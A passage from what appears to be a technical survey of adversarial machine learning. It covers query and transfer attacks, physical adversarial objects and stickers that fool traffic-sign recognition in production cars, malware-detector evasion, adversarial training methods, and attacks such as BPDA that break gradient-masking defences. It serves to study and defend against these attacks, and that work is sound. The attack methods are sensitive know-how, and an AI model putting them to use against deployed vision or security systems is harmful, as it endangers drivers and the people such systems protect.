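If the detector checks each account separately, an attacker can respond by spreading queries over many accounts. The attacker can also crop, shift or brighten each query slightly, which changes its fingerprint but hardly changes the model's answer. These alterations add a little noise to the scores, so the attacker has to average over more queries. The defender can compare queries across accounts and accept looser matches, but this produces more false alarms because ordinary customers also send similar pictures, such as video frames or several shots of the same scene.

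Transfer attacks almost entirely avoid detection that matches new queries against earlier ones. An attacker with public surrogate models searches on his own computer and sends only the finished image. He can also start a query attack from a transferred example, which may already be close to the decision boundary and need only a few more queries.

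## 2016–2026: Physical objects and deployed systems

The attacks described so far change the numbers that enter a model. Someone who wants to fool a camera has to change the scene in front of it, and cannot control the distance, angle or light. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier, and some still fooled it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that this test covered only nearly head-on views, and that software used printed markers to crop and straighten each photograph.

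According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such images would not easily fool classifiers under harder conditions, but two other groups soon made objects that did so from many positions. Both groups had included changes in viewpoint in their search.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues called their method expectation over transformation (EOT). Let x′ be what the attacker controls, such as the colours on an object's surface, and let t(x′) be the picture that reaches the classifier from one particular view. The attacker chooses a range of views, T, and a wrong label, l, and solves

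maximise E[log P(l | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))] over x′

Here E is the average over views drawn at random from T, and P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. The second term penalises visible differences from the original object, x, measured in a colour space where distance roughly matches the difference people see.

Suppose the attacker can change two colour values by a and b, each either +1 or −1. The wrong label's score rises by 2a − b from the front and by −a + 3b from the side. An attack on the front view alone sets a = +1 and b = −1, which raises the score by 3 from the front but lowers it by 4 from the side. EOT maximises the average of the two, 0.5a + b, so it sets both a and b to +1, which raises the score by 1 from the front and by 2 from the side.

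There are far too many views to average exactly, so each step uses a sample:

1. Draw a batch of random views.
2. Compute the picture for each view, then run one forward and one backward pass on it.
3. Average the gradients, take a step, and clip the colours to the valid range.
4. Repeat with a partly or wholly new batch.

For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views, so each step took 40 gradients, compared with one in PGD. They reused up to 32 of the views in the next step. This reduced the work of computing new poses, but each view still needed a new gradient because the colours had changed.

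They also needed a gradient through the rendering, which turns a surface pattern into a picture. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient consists of those weights. For objects they meant to print, they added camera noise, lighting changes and the printer's colour errors to the range of views.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (2018) reported tests on ten simulated objects, each altered to make a classifier return a chosen wrong label. Across 20 such labels per object, the classifier returned the chosen one in 83.4% of views on average. The researchers then 3D-printed two altered objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times from many sides. The classifier, Inception-v3, labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, another wrong class in 16% and a turtle in 2%.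 It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59%. It had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The results proved that a physical object can be made to fool a classifier from many angles, but two prints are too few to estimate how often the method works on other objects.

Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, and the method does not guarantee success for views outside that range.

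### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered full-sized road signs. They optimised the perturbation over real photographs of the sign as well as simulated changes, in case the simulated ones left out some physical effect. A mask confined the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign. To choose those parts, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the changes in a few places, and then put stickers there. Another penalty discouraged colours that a printer can't reproduce.

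The researchers photographed each stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed it from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

| Altered object | Label sought | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a printed poster | Speed limit 45 | 15 positions | 100% |
| Stop sign with stickers like graffiti lettering | Speed limit 45 | 15 positions | 66.67% |
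| Stop sign with black and white blocks | Speed limit 45 | 15 positions | 100% |
| Stop sign with black and white blocks | Speed limit 45 | Frames from the moving car | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with similar blocks, second classifier | Speed limit 80 | 15 positions | 80% |
| Stop sign with similar blocks, second classifier | Speed limit 80 | Frames from the moving car | 87.5% |
| Microwave oven with one sticker | Phone | 10 positions | 90% |

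The graffiti lettering failed five times, always at 10 feet or less, so a car that relied on this classifier might have recognized the sign correctly just before reaching it.

Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers, which they had trained themselves, and they cropped every picture to the sign by hand. With partly random cropping, the black and white blocks produced the attackers' chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A real car also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene before a classifier can read it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, Lu and colleagues found that these signs did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of the attack worked on a detector too. These were small research models from 2017, and the attack's success rates on them don't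 carry over to cars on sale today.

### One perturbation for many inputs

EOT averages over views of one object. An attacker can also average over different images, and look for a single perturbation that fools the model on most of them:

maximise E[L(f(x + δ), y)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here E is the average over images x and their correct labels y. Athalye and colleagues credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with showing that such universal perturbations exist.

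The attacker searches for a universal perturbation only once. A search of 1,000 steps on batches of 40 images takes 40,000 forward and 40,000 backward passes, as many as a 40-step PGD attack on 1,000 separate images. For each additional image, PGD needs another 40 of each, while the universal perturbation only has to be added to the image. However, the universal perturbation is somewhat weaker. A perfect search on each image would do at least as well under the same limit on perturbation size, since it could always choose the universal perturbation.

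Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, applied the idea to a printed sticker. The sticker replaces part of the picture completely, so there is no limit on how much those pixels change, but the attacker can't touch the rest. If A(p, x, t, s) is the image x with patch p pasted at place s after a rotation or rescaling t, the attack solves

maximise E[log P(l | A(p, x, t, s))] over p

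The average now covers images, locations and transformations, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance and can publish the patch for others to print.

In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches of different sizes at random places in 400 test images and plotted the success rate against patch size for five ImageNet networks. A patch trained on four of the networks could fool the fifth, and a photograph of a real toaster was much less effective than the patches. Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because the training task allows only one label per picture, so the network learns to label the most conspicuous object.

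Brown and colleagues' printed patch had some effect on a commercial image-recognition app it was not designed for, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. Patches also fall outside the usual norm budgets, so a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 may still fail when a small area changes completely.

### Production cars

The first tests on cars each covered a single system. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system while the car was driving. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam mention in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) that researchers at Tencent made a Tesla Model S change lanes by putting stickers on the road. These tests show that a product can fail, but they don't measure how common the weakness is.

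Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. To protect the manufacturers, they listed five cars without saying which one they had not tested: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They used three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: the detector version of the stop-sign sticker attack, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They had no access to the cars' recognition models, so they made the stickers using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

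The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons, and repeated every test three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For each type of sign a car could recognise, they paired each of three attacks with each of two surrogate detectors, giving six combinations.

| Car and sign | Combinations that worked | Does the car remember signs? |
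|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, while the original papers reported transfer rates averaging 51.6% between research models. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but never worked. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because the copies did about as well as the originals, or better, on the detectors they were designed for.

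One product has a serious fault despite the low average. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs, and one of them used the attack with the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%. Wang and colleagues reported the fault to the manufacturer. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this is generous because it counts all sales of all five candidate brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

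### Why the attacks on cars mostly failed

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise recognise the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

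If f₁ to fₘ are the attack's success rates in m successive stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, their formulas are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches of road, it hides a sign in all five 3% of the time and makes one appear in at least one 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested printed stop signs outdoors on research detectors to which they had full access. Their sticker attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. It worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. For a car that remembers earlier detections, the formula gives a success rate of 6.6%.

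The formula is likely to understate the success of hiding attacks because it multiplies the rates as if each stretch were independent of the last. The same sticker in the same light probably tends to work, or fail, several times in a row.

Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because Car 1 had no memory and resisted all six combinations, while Car 2 had memory and failed against two. Weak transfer to unfamiliar models would be enough to explain Car 1's result. The low speed may have helped the cars with memory, since the attack had to keep working for longer. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30. If an attack works 90% of the time in each second, the formula gives it about a 10% chance of working throughout the slow approach and 66% throughout the fast one.

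Wang and colleagues didn't test false signs on the cars, although their analysis suggests these are the greater danger. They calculated that, on six research detectors the attacker had no access to, the SIB attack would hide a sign from a car that remembers signs 12.4% of the time and make a false one appear 64.2% of the time.

In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe newer attacks, including posters that blend into the road surface and make detectors report objects that aren't there. Other attacks leave a sign looking normal for most of the day, such as reflective patches that affect the camera only when headlights shine on them at night. Another attack uses flickering LEDs. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker adds stripes to the sign in the image that people can't see on the sign itself. The experiments they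 recount mostly involve research detectors, simulators or scale models, and Wang and colleagues' comparison still appears to be the broadest test of production cars.

### Files that still have to run

Malware detectors are also commercial products. Attacking them poses a different difficulty from attacking image classifiers, because changing a few bytes of a program can make it crash. According to Aryal and colleagues, an altered malware file must still run and do what its author intended. Researchers have met both conditions by adding or changing bytes that don't affect what the program does.

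Many detectors work from a list of a file's features rather than the raw file. A gradient attack can alter those features directly, as Biggio and colleagues' PDF attack did. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) warns that such an attack is usable only if someone can build a real file with the altered features. A tester who alters only the feature list may count evasions that no working file could achieve.

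### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry presented "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" in 2023. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that watch networks for intruders, and explains why it is plausible. Outsiders don't have such a system's gradients and can't easily query it. Its input features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are much easier.

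*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined published examples of "real-world" attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. One of its categories covers academics who attacked realistic or even live systems without malice. The tests on cars also fit that description.

Failing to find attackers who compute adversarial examples is weak evidence that there are none, because a file that gets past a detector leaves no record of how its author made it. A stronger argument against their existence is that an attacker who can get past the detector with a crude trick has no reason to compute an adversarial example.

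People who test with gradients can accept all of this, because they want to find the fault before anyone else does. Eykholt and colleagues argue that defenders need to know what a powerful attacker could do, and that someone might reconstruct a car's model closely enough to attack it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could run a similar search using random changes, as Square Attack does. The random search would take longer, by an amount that depends on the model. The paper assumes that the two attackers behave alike but does not measure the difference. Car 2 is a better argument for testing with gradients, because gradients from public detectors exposed a fault in a car already on the road.

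Gradient attacks limited to small changes don't cover the crude tricks that real attackers seem to prefer, so testers have to try those separately. Bitton and colleagues add that the usual attack toolkits measure how well a model resists attack but don't account for how an organisation has deployed it. For example, a sign detector has the same robust accuracy whether or not the car keeps a record of the signs it has passed.

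## 2017–2026: Training networks on attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on FGSM images and tested it with the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and also tested it with PGD, a stronger attack. The network classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of images altered by seven steps of PGD. It scored lower on unaltered images (90.3%) than on FGSM images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect known as label leaking.

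Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network should train on the worst perturbation within the budget, and they wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E is the average over training images x with labels y. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the result:

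1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image with PGD from a random start.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and update the weights.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

If the true inner maximum of the loss is low enough for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on that image. But PGD may not find this maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the network resists every permitted perturbation.

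### Why the gradient at the attacked image is the right one

The best perturbation depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that training can treat it as fixed while it updates them. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any permitted perturbation causes on one image, and let δ* be the perturbation that causes it. If δ* is the only such perturbation and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

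∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ*), y)

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which starts at 1, and the attacker can choose only between perturbations A and B. The loss is 1 + 2w under A and 4 − 2w under B. At w = 1 these losses are 3 and 2, so A is worse. The slope under A is +2, so training on A lowers w, and at w = 0.9 the worst loss is 2.8. If the attack had found only B, training would have followed the slope of −2 and raised w to 1.1. The loss under B would have fallen to 1.8, but the worst loss would have risen to 3.2. The attack also has to run again after each update, because B becomes the worse perturbation once w falls below 0.75.

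Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLU units make the loss change slope abruptly and PGD finds local maxima, not necessarily the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a point where the slope changes abruptly. They added that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still lowers the worst loss within that region. This argument doesn't cover perturbations outside the region. Their experiments provide better evidence, since the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

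The table gives their CIFAR-10 results from 2017, with a budget of 8/255. The wide networks have layers ten times as wide as the narrow ones.

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Narrow | Unaltered | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |

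PGD training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by 8 points and the narrow one's by 13. On MNIST, very small networks trained on PGD images predicted the same digit for every image, while a larger one reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack.

The MNIST network had learned a partial shortcut. Only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters did anything, and each set pixels below some brightness to zero. If a pixel is darker than that threshold by more than ε, no permitted change can affect the filter's output. Unlike the digits, photographs aren't nearly black and white, which probably helps explain why the CIFAR-10 result was so much worse. The shortcut alone isn't enough, though. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image.

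### The cost of an attack at every step

A PGD attack with k steps takes k forward and k backward passes, and the weight update takes one more of each, so adversarial training needs about k + 1 times as many passes as ordinary training. Training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 rounds takes 5 million passes of each kind. Ten-step adversarial training takes 55 million, which turns a one-day training run into an eleven-day one.

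Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, describe an ImageNet network that other researchers had trained on 30-step attacks, at 31 times the ordinary cost, using 128 graphics processors. Their own proposal was to get the attack's gradients from work that training does anyway. A backward pass already runs through the whole network to reach the weights of the first layer, so continuing to the image takes little extra work. "Free" training uses both gradients from the same pass:

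1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with one gradient. Move the perturbation by ε in the direction of the other gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.
3. Repeat on the same batch, m times in all, so that the perturbation builds up over several steps.
4. Move to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

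To keep the total work constant, the programmer divides the number of rounds by m. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD with ten restarts and perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
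| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four GPUs and gave a robust accuracy of 43.4% at 2/255, compared with less than 0.1% for an ordinary network. Clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 64.4%. At 4/255, free training reached only 31.8%, while two-step PGD training reached 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long. Researchers still use free training when they need robust networks for other experiments, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

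### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted that a perturbation left over from one batch was a useful starting point for different images. They guessed that free training worked simply because its attack didn't start from zero, and they went back to FGSM with a random start:

δ₀ is drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε for each input

δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δ₀), y)), −ε, ε), with α = 1.25ε

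With a budget of 8 levels, α is 10. If the slope for an input is positive, a start at −5 ends at +5. A start at +3 would end at +13, so clipping brings it back to +8. Because the attack has only one step, training takes twice as much computation as usual, whatever the budget.

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about 6 minutes, compared with nearly 5,000 minutes for Mądry and colleagues' original code on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls so that training needs fewer rounds, and arithmetic with half the usual number of bits. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training also reached 45%, in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training about 2.8 times faster. Free training with these changes reached 45% too.

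"Fast is better than free" describes its method as just as effective as PGD training, which overstates its results. With longer training for each method on CIFAR-10, its method reached 46.06% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while PGD reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. On ImageNet at 2/255, it matched free training's robust accuracy (43.4% against 43.3%) in 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

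### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that a network trained with a one-step attack could become fairly robust and then, within a couple of rounds, lose all its accuracy under PGD, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting. It happened when FGSM started from a zero perturbation, and also when it started from a random one with a step size of 16/255. Both networks ended with a robust accuracy of 0.00% and a clean accuracy of about 85%, so a developer who checked only clean images would have missed the failure.

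In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) reported that around round 23 of training, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to resist only the single perturbation that FGSM tries. In the earlier example where FGSM jumps over the peak of the loss, one-step training would count the image as correctly classified, even though a smaller step causes an error.

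FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. To measure how nearly this is true, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η away:

alignment = average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in a single round. It also fell in a tiny network with one layer of four filters, which was small enough to inspect for the cause. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. Attempts to find such a filter in deep networks failed.

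Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of the random start to variety, since plain FGSM always moves every input by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every perturbation in ten-step PGD training to the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety wasn't necessary. They argued instead that the random start helps because clipping makes the perturbation shorter. At a budget of 8/255, the random start gives a root-mean-square change of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did almost as well, reaching 45.4% compared with 45.6% for the random start. A shorter step stays where the gradient is still accurate, but training still fails at larger budgets. With a random start, it worked up to a budget of 9/255, and robust accuracy collapsed to 0% at 10/255.

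Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the alignment falls:

penalty = λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

where λ sets its weight. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, which is good evidence that the loss of alignment helps to cause the collapse and isn't just a symptom. But the penalty depends on gradients, so training has to compute gradients of gradients, which made it three times slower than FGSM training. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign had nothing to fix there.

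A precaution that needs less computation is to run five-step PGD on one batch of training images after each round and stop training if accuracy on the attacked images suddenly drops. Wong and colleagues saved a network with 38.9% robust accuracy this way, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *SORA* (2026) uses plain FGSM training as a baseline to test whether other methods avoid the collapse.

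### Comparing the fast methods

Published results for fast training are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, schedules and data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network with more than 20 methods for 100 rounds each, without additional data, and repeated every run three times. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack.

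| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 30 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

Networks trained with plain FGSM scored well above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so a collapse later in training did not lower the score. FGSM-RS-CS is designed to make training converge smoothly, NuAT penalises outputs that change under noise, and LIET removes label information from the attack.

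Pan and Yao concluded that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation, but these methods clearly surpass only plain PGD. Averaging the weights over the course of training raised PGD's score by 6 points with almost no extra computation, and no one-step method beat that version on CIFAR-10. The best came within half a point in less than half the time, which is still a good trade-off. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, LIET scored 19.9% in 3.2 hours, while PGD with weight averaging scored 19.8% in 7.9 hours. Pan and Yao helped design LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

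Some methods were unreliable. NuAT, the best one-step method on CIFAR-10, fell to 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs. SSAT scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack, so a developer who tested it with PGD alone would have overestimated its robustness by 13 points.

### How far robust accuracy has risen

The RobustBench leaderboard allows any network and any training data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best known attacks leave Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network with a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The leaderboard gives 59.5% for a 2019 network, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page of benchmark results, lists 66.1% for a 2021 network. *Initial Query*, a copy of the leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists two 2023 networks at 70.69% and 71.07%. Both have a clean accuracy of about 93%, so the gain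 in robustness didn't reduce clean accuracy.

More data explains much of the rise. By 2020, according to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, only semi-supervised methods, which also learn from unlabelled images, had improved on standard PGD training. The two networks from 2023 trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10 provides. The one that scored 70.69% has the same architecture as the 2021 network, so its lead of 4.6 points must come from how it was trained. Its designers credited better diffusion models, which generated the images.

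This takes a lot of computation. One round of ten-step adversarial training on 50 million images needs 550 million forward and backward passes, the same number as 11,000 rounds of ordinary training on the original 50,000. Larger networks need even more computation. On ImageNet at 4/255, Shafahi and colleagues raised free training's robust accuracy from 31.8% to 36.0% by using a network three times as deep, which took 2.4 times as long to train. Those scores date from 2019 and don't indicate what current models can reach.

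Pan and Yao suspect that synthetic data also inflates the scores. Some of the hundreds of millions of generated images may closely resemble the test images, in which case the test partly measures how well the network has memorized its training data. The leaderboard would then overstate how robust these networks are on new photographs.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much further this approach could go in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. Using the results, they trained a network that reached about 74% under AutoAttack, a score that later work may have passed. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, but the exact figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated well past anything they trained.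 They judged that getting far beyond 74% by scaling alone would be impractical.

They also showed people images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object. The assumption that a permitted change preserves the true class therefore sometimes fails for small CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, and a perfect score would require matching labels that are no longer correct.

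## 2018–2025: Broken defences and the standard attack suite

Adversarial training takes many times the usual computation and tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, so researchers kept looking for defences that avoid both problems. Many of the alternatives withstood PGD until someone adjusted the attack. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. Each defence's developers argued that it worked against white-box attackers, but none offered a proof.

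Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, but obfuscated gradients result from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their reported accuracy held up.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

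The first kind, shattered gradients, are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step whose output jumps from one value to another. Suppose a defence rounds its input to one decimal place before classifying it. The input is a single number, x = 0.42, which the attacker may change by up to 0.2. The classifier's score is 0.55 minus the rounded number, and a score below zero means the wrong class. A tiny change to x leaves the rounded number at 0.4, so the slope is zero and PGD never moves. But x = 0.57 rounds to 0.6 and gives a score of −0.05, so it is an adversarial example, and reaching it takes a change of only 0.15.

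Athalye and colleagues get past the rounding with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the defence exactly as it is. The backward pass replaces the jumping step with a smooth function that gives similar values. Rounding hardly changes a number, so the smooth function here can simply return its input. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, then

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), computed at z = g(x)

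In the example, this gives a slope of −1, so the attacker raises x. With steps of 0.05, the attack runs as follows.

| Step | x | Rounded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.6 | −0.05 |

The second step achieves nothing. The approximate gradients are slightly inaccurate on real networks too, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The forward pass has to use the real function. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth version in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

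Thermometer encoding is a defence with shattered gradients. It turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against their own weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

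The second kind, stochastic gradients, comes from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image, so the gradient for one set of choices does not reliably apply to the next. Attackers can instead average the gradient over many random draws. This method, expectation over transformation, was also used to make the 3D-printed turtle. One defence resizes and pads each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack on many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce the defence's accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

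The third kind, vanishing or exploding gradients, arises when a defence runs a long loop to clean up each image before classifying it. Backpropagating through the loop is like backpropagating through an extremely deep network. Over 100 rounds, a gradient that halves each time shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, while one that is multiplied by 1.5 each time grows to about 4 × 10¹⁷ times its original size. The attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop in the backward pass, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

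The table shows the results for the seven defences. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Defence | Data | Gradients | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing the image or rebuilding it from clean patches | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
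| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | Designers' own attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Randomly switching off units | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | Tested only with a one-step attack | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | Vanishing | Over 95% | 55% |

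The detector's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. It accepted as harmless 97% of the adversarial examples that an ordinary attack, not aimed at the detector, had pushed far into the wrong class. It accepted unaltered images at almost the same rate.

Defense-GAN is the defence that the attacks only partly broke. It searches the output of a generator, a network that produces images of digits, for the image closest to the input, and classifies that image. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect search would return unchanged. These examples were only 1.46 times as far from the originals as those that fooled an unprotected network. But the actual search is imperfect and often changed them enough to undo the attack. Against this search, BPDA succeeded on 45% of images. Some of the defence's remaining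 accuracy therefore comes from search errors, which might be predictable with a better attack.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
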